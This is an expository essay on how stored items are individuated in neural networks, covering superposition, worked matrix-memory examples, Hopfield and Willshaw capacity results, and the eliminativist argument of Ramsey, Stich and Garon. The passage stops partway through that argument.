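# Superposition and the individuation of representations in neural networks

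## Networks, stored items and the question of individuation

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Such networks recognise faces, translate text and, in the form of large language models, hold conversations. To do this, a network has to store many pieces of information, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France or that "keys" is a plural noun. The problem of individuation is to say what inside the network makes one of these pieces a single representation, distinct from the others and the same from one occasion to the next.

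Philosophers took up the problem in the late 1980s, when networks had become a serious rival to the digital computer as a model of the mind. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued then that some networks contain nothing that could count as a separate belief. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain what trained networks do by their internal workings, arrived at a related problem through their own attempts to find representations. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), early work looked for single units that matched a recognisable visual concept, but representations do not always line up with single units, so researchers began looking for patterns across many units.

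### Units, weights and activations

Each unit, or neuron, has at any moment a numerical value, its activation. Input units take their values from outside the network (the brightness of a pixel, say), output units give the result, and hidden units lie in layers between the two. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the basic step: a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies an activation function and passes the result to the next layer. For a unit $j$ with inputs $x_i$,

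$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,x_i + b_j\Big).$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative one inhibits it. The bias $b_j$ is a constant for unit $j$ that shifts the level the weighted sum must reach before the unit responds. A common choice of $f$ leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

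For example, a network might have two input units and three hidden units. The first hidden unit has weights 2 and −1, the second has −1 and 1, and the third has 1 and 2. Only the first has a bias, which is −0.5. The input (1, 0.5) gives the sums 1, −0.5 and 2. Negative sums become 0, so the activations are (1, 0, 2). The input (0, 1) gives the sums −1.5, 1 and 2, so the activations are (0, 1, 2).

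A list of three numbers is a vector, and it gives a point in the layer's activation space, a three-dimensional space with one axis for each hidden unit. A layer of ten thousand units has a space of ten thousand dimensions, but distance and angle work there as they do in three. (The two points above are about 1.41 apart, and the arrows to them from zero meet at about 37 degrees.) Training tends to give this geometry a meaning. According to *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), in a network that turns images into vectors, distances, angles and clusters correspond to relations of meaning between the images.

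The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes supervised training in which a network's weights begin as random numbers. The trainer presents an example, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would bring the two closer. Backpropagation is the procedure that calculates the adjustments. A language model learns in this way to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), over millions or billions of examples. Much of the philosophical difficulty arises because each adjustment involves all the weights, so an example about Paris and an example about plural nouns can both alter the same ones.

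### What persists and what is momentary

The second input to the small network above produced new activations but left the six weights and one bias unchanged. Weights and biases ("the weights" usually refers to both) persist between inputs, while the network computes activations for each particular input.

Philosophers make a similar distinction about beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. He has this belief occurrently when the thought is at the front of his mind, and only dispositionally the rest of the time. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) applies the distinction to networks, with occurrent attitudes in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and the counterpart of that belief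 in a network would be in the weights.

In *Distributed Representations*, a 1986 chapter that set the terms for much of the later debate, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart describe networks in which an inactive pattern does not exist anywhere. The weights make it possible to re-create the pattern, but they contain no dormant copy of it. This conflicts with a familiar picture of memory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the warehouse model, in which memory stores a representation and recall brings that same representation out for use.

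The question "which part of the network represents that Paris is the capital of France?" can be about weights or about activations, and the answers may differ. Two facts could depend on exactly the same weights and still produce clearly different patterns of activation at different times.

Dispositions in general do not each have their own part either. Corina, another character in the encyclopedia's entry, can run a six-minute mile, and she keeps this ability while she sleeps. Her ability to run for a bus is a different disposition, but it uses the same legs. Much of the philosophers' disagreement is about whether beliefs can share parts in this way or whether each belief must be a separate thing with its own place.

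Not every belief can be stored as a separate item. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and no memory stores all of these one by one. Philosophers who take beliefs to be stored representations usually reply that only some beliefs are explicit, and that the rest follow quickly from those. The question of individuation is about the explicit beliefs. Identifying them is part of the problem in a network, whereas in a filing system one can see which they are.

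### Vehicle and content

A blue line on a hiking map represents a river. The line is a strip of ink perhaps ten centimetres long, while the river runs for five kilometres. Philosophers call the line the vehicle of the representation and what it represents (that a river runs here) the content. Vehicle and content can vary independently. A spoken sentence could have the same content as the line, and an identical line on another map could represent a footpath. If the river has changed course, the content is wrong even though nothing is wrong with the ink.

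In a network, the candidate vehicles include the activation of one unit, a pattern over a layer, a direction in activation space, and an arrangement of weights. The contents are what these stand for, such as dog heads, curves, or the capital of France. The word "feature" is often used for both. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay written for interpretability researchers, collects passages from the field's best-known papers in which features are parts of the network, connected by weights, and others in which they are properties of the picture, such as the colour red. The distinction is clearer if "feature" is kept for the property that the network represents, and the direction or neuron is treated as its vehicle.

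Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, reports that theorists usually count two representational vehicles as the same if they affect downstream processing in the same way. On this view, map lines in two shades of blue are one kind of line if no reader ever treats the shades differently. The criterion also rules out tree rings as representations for the tree, because they carry information about its age but nothing in the tree uses it.

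Millière and Buckner turn this idea into two testable conditions. Their example is whether a language model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural.

- The information condition requires that the number of the subject can be read from the activations. Researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier, to do the reading, and then try it on new sentences.
- The use condition requires that the model relies on this information. Here researchers remove the information about number, leave the rest intact as far as they can, and see whether the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects.

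A successful probe shows that the activations carry information, but the network may not use it, just as a tree does not use the record of its age in its rings. Millière and Buckner note that even carrying information and using it are not enough for a full theory of content, because a representation must be capable of being wrong, and that requires an account of what the vehicle is supposed to indicate. Most accounts base this on the history of selection or training that produced the vehicle.

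Dispositionalists deny that a belief needs a vehicle. They hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react in the fitting ways, whatever goes on inside. On their view, a network could believe a fact without having a separable vehicle for it. The search for vehicles is therefore most relevant to philosophers who take beliefs to be inner representations that cause behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these are probably the majority of contemporary philosophers of mind.

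### Local and distributed coding

In the simplest arrangement, which Hinton and colleagues call a local representation, each item has its own unit. The standard example is the grandmother neuron, which fires when, and only when, a person thinks of their grandmother. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many items. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to read English text aloud, for example, developed one characteristic pattern across all its hidden units for consonants and another for vowels, with no single unit standing for either.

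Only the second half of that definition makes it difficult to individuate items. An item might be spread over fifty units that do nothing else. Losing one unit would then do little harm, but the fifty together would still belong to that item alone. The philosopher Tim van Gelder, whose analysis LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarises, called this merely "extended" and reserved a stronger sense of "distributed" for superposition, in which different items use the same resources.

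One reason for a network to share units is that it uses them more efficiently. Hinton and colleagues consider how precisely a set of units can register the position of a point. If each unit covers a small zone of its own, precision grows only with the $k$th root of the number of units, where $k$ is the number of dimensions. If the zones are large and overlap, precision is proportional to $n r^{k-1}$, for $n$ units with zones of radius $r$. For a feature with six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the precision by 32. Each active unit locates the point less precisely, but the combination of active units locates it far more precisely. The scheme breaks down when many points are close together, because one can no longer tell which combination of points produced the pattern.

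Distributed coding also helps a network generalise. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. The learning procedure changes the connections from the units in the chimpanzee pattern. Many of those units also belong to the gorilla pattern, so the network now tends to associate gorillas with onions too. If each animal had its own unit, the gorilla unit's connections would stay the same, and generalisation would need some extra process.

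Real networks are not purely of either kind. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recall studies from the mid-2010s that found individual neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets or line length in networks not designed to contain them. The difference also has practical effects. In an experiment that LibreTexts recounts, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone trained a network on a logic problem, worked out how local a function each of its 16 hidden units had, and then disabled one unit at a time. Disabling more local units caused more severe and more specific deficits.

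### Four tests

The question "Which part of the network represents this item?" combines at least four separate questions, and a network might meet the criteria for some but not others.

1. **Locating.** Can one point to the vehicle of this item, as opposed to the vehicle of everything the system has stored?
2. **Causing.** Can the item by itself bring something about, while other stored items play no part?
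3. **Changing.** Can one add, alter or remove the item and leave the rest as they were?
4. **Sharing.** Can another system, with other contents and another history, have the same one?

A filing cabinet with one fact per sheet and one sheet per folder passes all four tests, because each item has its own place. The fact about chimpanzees and onions is in the folder marked "chimpanzees". If a zookeeper reads that sheet and orders onions, the sheet helped to cause the order, and the sheet on bicycle tax did not. Shredding one sheet leaves the other intact. Another zoo can put a photocopy into a cabinet full of quite different papers, and the two zoos then have the same fact on file. A network with strictly local coding comes close to this arrangement. Hinton and colleagues remark that a dedicated unit serves as a "handle" to which one can attach further properties, such as a name.

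When stored items don't have separate places, the locating test and the changing test can give different results. An ordinary map is an example. The symbol for a mountain is easy to locate, but moving it north also changes the mountain's distance from the coast and the direction of the walk to the nearest village. The map therefore passes the locating test but, for those facts at least, fails the changing test.

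In a network with distributed coding, each test needs more careful wording. Hinton and colleagues say that the memory of one item has no particular place, because each connection helps to store many items. That rules out a folder, but not obviously a less familiar sort of vehicle, such as a direction in activation space or a pattern running through all the weights, and someone has to decide whether finding one of those would count as locating the item. The causing test raises a different problem. When Kai tells his daughter that garden snails are hermaphrodites, we naturally think that his belief about snails explains the remark and his belief about the number of planets does not. If both beliefs depended on the same weights, and all those weights were active when he spoke, some further fact would have to determine which belief caused the remark.

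The changing test should not require that a change to one item leave all others untouched. Someone who learns something new about chimpanzees may reasonably revise an opinion about gorillas, and this hardly shows that the two opinions were one. Theories of human belief differ on how far such effects reach. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a single "web of belief", in which any change can alter the whole, with stores of separate fragments, in which a person can update one belief and leave even logically related ones untouched. Damage without a reason would count against separate items, as when learning a fact about chimpanzees damages a stored fact about bicycles.

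It is hard to say when even two people share a representation. Ani and Sanjay both believe that salmon are fish, but Ani thinks that whales are fish too. Atomists say that the two have the same belief about salmon, while holists say that the difference over whales makes it a slightly different belief. Networks add a difficulty about vehicles. One network may have three hidden units and another three thousand, so their activation spaces have different axes and can't be compared unit by unit. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has proposed comparing how activation patterns cluster and how the clusters relate to each other, since networks of different sizes might have these in common.

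## What superposition means, with a worked example

The filing cabinet passes all four tests because no sheet in it holds two facts. Tim van Gelder based his account of distributed representation on the opposite arrangement, superposition, in which several contents occupy the same space, so that a single state of the system represents many things at once. In *Distributed Representation* (1989), he complained that researchers found distributed representations in all sorts of places and described them in as many different ways, and he proposed superposition as the common element. He developed the idea further in papers of 1991 and 1992.

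### Van Gelder's definition

Extension, the spreading of an item over many units, is not enough for superposition. LibreTexts, following van Gelder's 1991 chapter, gives the example of Stephen Kosslyn's theory of mental images. On that theory, an image occupies an area of the cortex and so extends over a great many neurons, but it would be odd to call it distributed in the connectionists' sense. People often cite resistance to damage as an advantage of distributed representations, but it requires only extension, so it is not evidence that items share anything.

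Superposed items may share units, in which case each item is a different pattern of activity over the same units. They may instead share weights, so that a single set of weights stores many associations.

Sharing can be partial, so superposition comes in degrees. Suppose two items use ten weights each and have five of them in common. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sets of weights that the two items use, a simple measure of the sharing is

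$$\frac{|R_1\cap R_2|}{|R_1\cup R_2|},$$

the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Here that is 5/15, or one third. It would be 0 for two sheets in a filing cabinet and 1 for two items that use exactly the same weights. The number of items matters too, since a weight can serve two associations or two thousand.

Any such measure depends on what counts as a resource. Two letters typed on one sheet of paper share the sheet but no square centimetre of it, and two files on a memory chip share the chip but none of its cells. Everything counts as superposed if the units are large enough, and nothing does if they are small enough. A reasonable rule is to count the smallest parts that can vary independently and affect the processing, which for stored items are single weights. Splitting a weight of 1 into a half for each of two items would be too fine, because nothing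 in the network receives the halves separately and the weight has the same effect however it came about.

The rule works less well for activations. Suppose two neurons represent two features, one with the direction (1, 1) and the other with (1, −1). Both neurons take part in both features, so if we count neurons, the features overlap completely. But the directions are at right angles, so a later unit can read either feature without interference from the other, as if each had its own neuron. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, sets this case aside as a trivial kind of distribution because it is only a local code with the axes rotated. So van Gelder's definition gives an answer for activations only after we choose the axes, and Olah and van Gelder would choose differently.

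Classical models, which connectionists meant to oppose, raise a different difficulty. In a semantic network, where labelled nodes stand for concepts and properties, the node "has wings" is linked to both "canary" and "robin". It helps represent both birds, which looks like superposition by van Gelder's definition. Many connectionist models build concepts out of shared "microfeatures" in the same way, so LibreTexts concludes that superposition does not distinguish connectionist models from classical ones.

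In *Superpositional connectionism*, the philosopher Andy Clark (1993) concedes part of this, granting that classical systems can and do break concepts into microfeatures and that some even learn statistically, as networks do. He thinks networks are distinctive because they create many distributed representations and store them on top of one another. He expects the difference to show mainly during learning, and when a network trained on one task is then trained on another. This seems right in the bird example. Adding a penguin to a semantic network adds a node and some links and leaves the old links unchanged, whereas training a neural network on penguins changes weights that its responses to canaries depend on.

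Van Gelder could also return to the stricter wording of his dissertation, in which one state represents many contents. The list of features for a canary is not also the list for a robin, so semantic networks would no longer qualify. But neither would some standard connectionist examples, since the activity pattern for chimpanzees isn't also the pattern for gorillas. The strict wording fits a set of weights much better than it fits a pattern of activity. Van Gelder later became less confident. In his encyclopedia entry *Distributed vs. local representation*, he allows that defining distribution by which resources correspond to which items may be misguided, and that its essence may lie in some other property.

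### Composition and superposition

The canary and the robin share part of a description, which Olah argues is different in kind from superposition. He calls it composition, meaning that the network represents an object by combining features, each with its own vehicle. He takes his examples from a 1989 paper by Simon Thorpe, in which on-or-off neurons represent coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes give sixteen possible objects, and the codes compare as follows.

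| Code | Neurons needed | What represents a green square |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One neuron that responds only to green squares |
| Compositional | 8 | The neuron for green together with the neuron for square |
| Dense | 4 | An arbitrary pattern, such as on, off, on, on |

Olah thinks the last two codes save neurons in unrelated ways, although Thorpe's names for the codes suggest a single scale from local to highly distributed, and the number of neurons falls along that scale. The compositional code changes the features, from "green square" to "green" and "square". The dense code represents whole objects again and puts all sixteen in superposition over the same four neurons.

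The codes also differ in what a later neuron can extract with a weighted sum. From the local code it can pick out any set of objects, such as black circles and white triangles without black triangles or white circles. From the compositional code it can easily pick out everything green, but not that mixed set. From the dense code it can't pick out most colours and shapes without a non-linear step. Olah warns that a probe for "red" would succeed on the local code by adding up the neurons for all the red objects, even though the code has no feature for red. Here too, a network meets the information condition but may fail the use condition.

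Counting shows why composition and superposition compete. A group of $m$ on-off neurons has $2^m$ possible states. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, the network needs $2^n$ different states, so $n$ cannot exceed $m$. If only one feature ever occurs at a time, almost $2^m$ of them will fit. In between, the limit depends on how many features can occur together. For twenty neurons, which have 1,048,576 states, the largest possible numbers of features are:

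- 20, if any combination can occur
- 184, if at most three occur at once
- 1,447, if at most two occur at once
- 1,048,575, if at most one occurs at a time

These are upper limits from counting states, and they don't show whether a network could decode such a code. Thorpe also describes a code that mixes the strategies. Neurons A and B together represent green, and D and E together represent square. Colours are in superposition with other colours and shapes with other shapes, but any colour can still combine with any shape.

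People often credit distributed representations both with good generalisation and with the capacity to represent more items than there are neurons. If Olah is right, a network can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other. The generalisation comes from composition, as when a network extends what it has learned about chimpanzees to gorillas because the two patterns share a part. The extra capacity comes from superposition. Composition causes little trouble for individuation. For example, "green" has its own vehicle in the compositional code, however many objects it helps to represent.

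### Sharing weights and sharing neurons

Van Gelder applied "superposition" to both units and weights, and the word still has both uses. In weight superposition, a network stores several items in the same weights. In activation superposition, it represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in activation space. Philosophers who write about belief in networks mostly mean weight superposition, while interpretability researchers mostly mean activation superposition.

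Superposition in activations and superposition in weights can each occur without the other. A network with four input units and two input patterns at right angles has no activation superposition, but both patterns may depend on all its weights. The reverse can happen in a network that represents three features with two neurons, where each feature has its own input unit with one weight to each neuron. The three feature directions have to overlap because a plane has room for only two at right angles, but each of the six weights serves only one feature.

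They also differ in timing. Weights persist, so stored items share them all the time, even items that haven't been used for years. A feature in the activations suffers interference only from features present at the same time. Psychologists worry about a related problem, the superposition catastrophe, in which two words or faces active at once in an unselective code blend into an ambiguous pattern. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (Bowers et al., 2014) reports that a network that had to hold several words in memory at once developed units that responded very selectively.

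### Two items in eight weights

A small matrix memory makes weight superposition concrete. It has four input units and two output units, hence eight weights, and it has no biases and no activation function. Each item is an association between a key, which is a pattern on the input units, and an output:

- Item 1 pairs the key $x_1 = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2$ with the output $y_1 = (1, 1)$.
- Item 2 pairs the key $x_2 = (1, -1, 1, -1)/2$ with the output $y_2 = (1, -1)$.

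To store an item, one adds to each weight the product of the values at its two ends. The resulting table of products is the outer product of output and key, written $yx^{\mathsf T}$. Starting from weights of zero, storing both items gives

$$W = y_1x_1^{\mathsf T} + y_2x_2^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

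Each row holds the weights into one output unit. To retrieve an item, we put its key on the input units, and each output unit computes its weighted sum. For $x_1$ both sums are ½ + ½ = 1, so the output is (1, 1), which is correct. For $x_2$ the sums are ½ + ½ = 1 and −½ − ½ = −1, so the output is (1, −1), which is also correct.

Retrieval works because of the relation between the keys. The dot product of two vectors, which one gets by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up, measures how far they overlap. Each key has a dot product of 1 with itself, and the two keys have a dot product of 0 with each other, which means they are at right angles (orthogonal). So

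$$Wx_1 = y_1(x_1\cdot x_1) + y_2(x_2\cdot x_1) = y_1 \cdot 1 + y_2 \cdot 0 = y_1.$$

Storing either item raises or lowers each of the eight weights by a half, so the items share all their resources on the measure above. Four of the weights still end up at zero, because one item raised them and the other lowered them by the same amount. A connection with a weight of zero may therefore still have been used to store items.

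Subtracting $y_1x_1^{\mathsf T}$ removes item 1 and leaves only the second of the two tables. The key $x_1$ then gives (0, 0), and $x_2$ still gives (1, −1). The subtraction changes all eight weights but erases only one item. Item 1 therefore passes the changing test but fails the locating test, if "locating" means finding a group of weights that belongs to the item. Losing the top left weight, by contrast, harms both items without erasing either. When that weight drops from 1 to 0, the keys give (½, 1) and (½, −1).

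### The same matrix with other items

The rows (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) could also have come from storing two quite different items:

- Item A pairs the key $(1, 0, 1, 0)/2$ with the output $(1, 0)$.
- Item B pairs the key $(0, 1, 0, 1)/2$ with the output $(0, 1)$.

These keys are shorter than the earlier ones. Each has a dot product of only ½ with itself, so the storing step has to double the outer product for the key to bring back its output at full size. With that adjustment,

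$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The result is the same matrix, so it responds to every input in the same way. But items A and B share no weights, while items 1 and 2 share all of them. Superposition is therefore a relation between a set of weights and a chosen list of items, and we can't determine it from the weights alone.

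Whether an erasure is clean also depends on which items we take the memory to hold. Subtracting $y_1x_1^{\mathsf T}$ removed item 1 and left item 2 intact. If we instead take the memory to hold A and B, the same subtraction damages both. A's key now gives (½, −½) instead of (1, 0), and B's gives (−½, ½) instead of (0, 1).

There are infinitely many such lists. For any angle $\theta$, the keys $\cos\theta\,x_1 + \sin\theta\,x_2$ and $-\sin\theta\,x_1 + \cos\theta\,x_2$, with the outputs mixed in the same proportions, add up to the same $W$. Items A and B correspond to 45 degrees, apart from a change of scale. The singular value decomposition, the standard method for splitting a matrix into simple parts, does not single out one of these lists, because it gives a unique set of parts only when they differ in strength, and here both have strength $\sqrt2$. Even when its answer is unique, its parts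 are always at right angles, and stored items need not be.

So the matrix alone does not determine which items were stored in it. We could identify them from a record of what was stored, and perhaps from knowing which keys the rest of the system ever presents. Both are easy to get for the toy memory. A large trained network comes with a record of its training examples, but that record does not list the items the network stores.

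### Interference

Four input units allow at most four keys at right angles to one another, and keys from real data will rarely be at right angles. A third key, $x_3 = (1, 1, 1, -1)/2$, has a dot product of 0.5 with each of the earlier keys. So even before anyone stores an item under it, it produces the output (1, 0), half of $y_1$ plus half of $y_2$.

Suppose we use the same rule to store item 3, which pairs $x_3$ with the output $y_3 = (-1, 1)$. The rows of the matrix become (½, −½, ½, ½) and (½, 1½, ½, ½), and the matrix now gives the wrong output for all three items.

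| Key | Stored output | Retrieved output |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| $x_2$ | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| $x_3$ | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |

For keys of length 1, the general formula is

$$Wx_k = y_k + \sum_{i\neq k}(x_i\cdot x_k)\,y_i.$$

The sum on the right is the interference, or cross-talk. Each of the other items adds its own output in proportion to the overlap between its key and the cue. If the correct outputs are all 1 or −1, output units that keep only the sign of their sums will repair items 1 and 2 completely. They can't repair item 3, because its first value is 0 and has no sign.

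When keys overlap, erasing one item changes what the others retrieve. Subtracting $y_1x_1^{\mathsf T}$ from the new matrix changes the response to $x_3$ from (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0.5). This is an improvement, since both signs are now right, but erasing an item can also make retrieval worse.

Sometimes a different cue avoids the interference. Smolensky (1988), in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, studied networks that represent structures such as strings of letters by adding up outer products on the same units. He notes that correct retrieval is possible even when the patterns that serve as keys are not at right angles, as long as they are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The three keys here meet that condition. The cue (0, 1, 0, −1) has a dot product of 0 with $x_1$ and $x_2$ and of 1 with $x_3$,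 so it retrieves exactly (−1, 1). But working out this cue requires knowing all the stored keys, and five keys in a four-dimensional space cannot be linearly independent.

Interference can be useful. Hinton and colleagues point out that the same effect that spoils the recall of unrelated items also carries a fact about chimpanzees over to gorillas. When items are unrelated, storing each one as very slight changes to very many weights reduces the interference somewhat. The changes all help recall when the item's own key is presented, but for an unrelated key some help and others hinder, so they largely cancel.

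### How much such a memory can hold

The physicist John Hopfield used the cancelling of errors in a network that became the standard model of this kind of storage. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) connects every neuron to every other and associates each pattern with itself, so that part of a pattern can call up the whole. The storage rule is again a sum of outer products. The neurons update one at a time, in random order, each turning on if its weighted sum is above a threshold and off if it is below, until the network settles.

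The thresholds matter when a cue is ambiguous. If the cue is a mixture of 60% $x_1$ and 40% $x_2$, the two-item matrix returns the same mixture of the outputs, (1, 0.2), which matches neither item's output. Hopfield's network would most probably settle on the item with the larger share.

Hopfield estimated the network's capacity by comparing signal with noise. When one of $n$ stored patterns is active in a network of $N$ neurons, the weighted sum at each neuron includes a signal of size $N/2$ that pushes it towards the correct value. The other patterns add random noise of typical size $\sqrt{(n-1)N/2}$. With 100 neurons and 10 patterns, the signal is 50 and the noise about 21, so slightly under 1% of the neurons should be wrong and a pattern should have about a 40% chance of having no errors. In Hopfield's simulations, 60% had none. With 5 patterns, recall was almost always perfect. With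 15, about half the patterns came back with fewer than five errors, and the rest changed into quite different patterns. Hopfield concluded that a network can store about $0.15N$ patterns before recall errors become severe.

Later figures differ because they define successful recall differently. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, used methods from statistical physics and found a limit of about $0.14N$ if the network may return a state that differs slightly from the stored pattern. *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987) requires exact recall, which makes the limit grow more slowly than $N$.

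| Result | Requirement | Limit | For 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield | About half the patterns return with few errors | $0.15N$ | 150 |
| Amit and colleagues | Patterns return almost intact | about $0.14N$ | 140 |
| *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* | Most patterns return exactly | $N/(2\ln N)$ | 72 |
| *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* | Every pattern returns exactly | $N/(4\ln N)$ | 36 |

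The logarithmic formulas strictly hold only for very large networks, but they agree well with Hopfield's small simulations. For 100 neurons, they give about 11 and 5 patterns. LibreTexts also gives a figure of $0.18N$ and credits it to two papers. One is the source of the logarithmic formulas. The other, by Abu-Mostafa and St. Jacques, set an upper bound of $N$, according to *Beyond the Maximum Storage Capacity Limit in Hopfield Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). The $0.18N$ figure matches neither result and is probably a mistake.

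According to Hopfield, each new pattern adds a little noise to all the others, and once the network is past its limit, every memory becomes irretrievable, including those that worked before. One remedy he describes is to keep each weight between −3 and 3 by ignoring any change that would take it further. New patterns then gradually overwrite old ones, so only recent patterns can be retrieved.

These limits depend on the storage rule and the kind of pattern. *Robust Exponential Memory in Hopfield Networks* (2018) reports that no learning rule can store more than $2N$ random patterns in which about half the neurons are on, but that nearly $N^2$ will fit if the patterns are mostly zeros. According to *Modern Hopfield Networks for graph embedding* (2022), Hopfield networks with stronger non-linear functions can store a number of patterns that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

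An older design took advantage of patterns that are mostly zeros. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969) proposed it in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* as an improvement on the hologram, then a popular model of memory. Each weight is 0 or 1. Storing a pair of patterns sets every weight from an active input unit to an active output unit to 1, and weights that are already 1 stay the same. At retrieval, an output unit fires only if its weights from all the active input units are 1.

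A short calculation gives the capacity. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the weights are 1 and that each input pattern has $k$ active units. An output unit that ought to stay silent fires by accident with probability $p^k$, so with $N$ output units $p^k$ should be no more than about $1/N$. Larger values of $p$ mean that more pairs are in store, but they also require larger patterns, each of which uses up more weights. For large networks the two effects combine to give

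$$\ln\frac{1}{1-p}\times\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

bits per weight. This is greatest when half the weights are 1, and it then equals $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Palm (1980), in *On associative memory*, calculated more than 6,500 bits for a matrix of 100 by 100 weights and more than 688,000 for one of 1,000 by 1,000, which is 0.65 and 0.69 bits per weight. An ordinary list in computer memory stores one bit in each one-bit cell, so complete sharing costs this memory less than a third of its space. Hopfield tried a version of his own network in which each weight kept only its sign, and with 100 neurons it held about 1,250 bits in some 5,000 weights, a quarter of a bit each.

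The Willshaw memory's simple weights make it hard to remove an item. In the matrix memory, each item adds an amount to the weights that one can later subtract. In the Willshaw memory, a weight of 1 may come from one pair or from fifty, and the memory doesn't record how many. Setting an item's weights back to 0 also removes them from every other item that needs them, and an output unit that has lost even one of those weights no longer fires for the full key.

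## The argument that shared weights contain no separate beliefs

In the matrix memory, two items shared all eight weights. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory stored its contents in roughly this way, people would have no beliefs.

An eliminativist about some kind of thing denies that things of that kind exist. Chemists became eliminativists about phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, once they could explain burning by oxygen. Eliminativists about belief expect that a better explanation will likewise lead us to conclude that there are no beliefs, desires or other propositional attitudes (states such as hoping or fearing that something is so).

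The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When people explain one another by their beliefs, they assume propositional modularity, the thesis that beliefs are functionally discrete, semantically interpretable states with causal roles of their own.
2. Neural networks of a certain kind contain no such states.
3. So, if networks of that kind are the right models of human memory, there are no beliefs.

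Ramsey and colleagues concluded only that if such models are right, people do not have beliefs. They did not argue that the models are right, and in 1990 they thought it too early to tell how the models would fare. Someone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can accept the whole argument and conclude that the models are wrong. For that reason, Ramsey and colleagues expected Fodor and Pylyshyn, two leading critics of connectionism, to welcome the argument.

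### What people assume about beliefs

We readily say that someone has gained or lost a single belief. For example, Henry might forget during a nap that his car keys are in the refrigerator, and forget nothing else. This story makes sense, which is evidence that we think of beliefs as functionally discrete.

It doesn't follow that we think of beliefs as independent in every way. Nobody could believe that the keys are in the refrigerator without knowing something about keys and refrigerators. When Henry learns where the keys are, he will probably also conclude that they are not in his jacket, but he may not. People sometimes know where a thing is and still look for it somewhere else. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, adds that people rarely lose only one belief at a time. Someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something, and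 that nobody can ring him. Egan still grants that people assume something like propositional modularity.

The other main example is about causes. A butler says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief would be enough to expose the lie. When Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, we suppose there is a fact about whether he relied on the belief about the hotel, the belief about the train, or both. He may have believed for months that the hotel was closed without that belief playing any part in his conclusion.

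Desires work in the same way. Alice wants to send e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she could do either at her office. On the common-sense view, if she goes there, only one of these desires may have caused her to go, even though the other would have done so on its own.

Propositional modularity also requires that the states have contents that matter to what they do. For example, people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby. Such generalisations group people by what they believe, whatever else is true of them.

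Most psychological models of memory before connectionism fitted these assumptions. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, and a psychologist can delete one node without changing the rest. It also makes sense to ask which propositions a given search activated. For example, a search may end without reaching the proposition that cats have paws.

### Two small networks

The second premise is about networks that meet three conditions:

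- The network stores its information across many weights and biases, and one can't isolate the part that represents a particular proposition.
- The individual hidden units do not stand for anything recognisable, such as fur or dogs.
- The modeller intends the network as a theory of how memory works at the psychological level, in competition with semantic networks. It is not a proposal about how the brain might implement a semantic network.

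The conflict depends on the last condition, which concerns how to interpret a network. If a connectionist network only showed how neurons implement a semantic network, the separate beliefs would still exist at the higher level.

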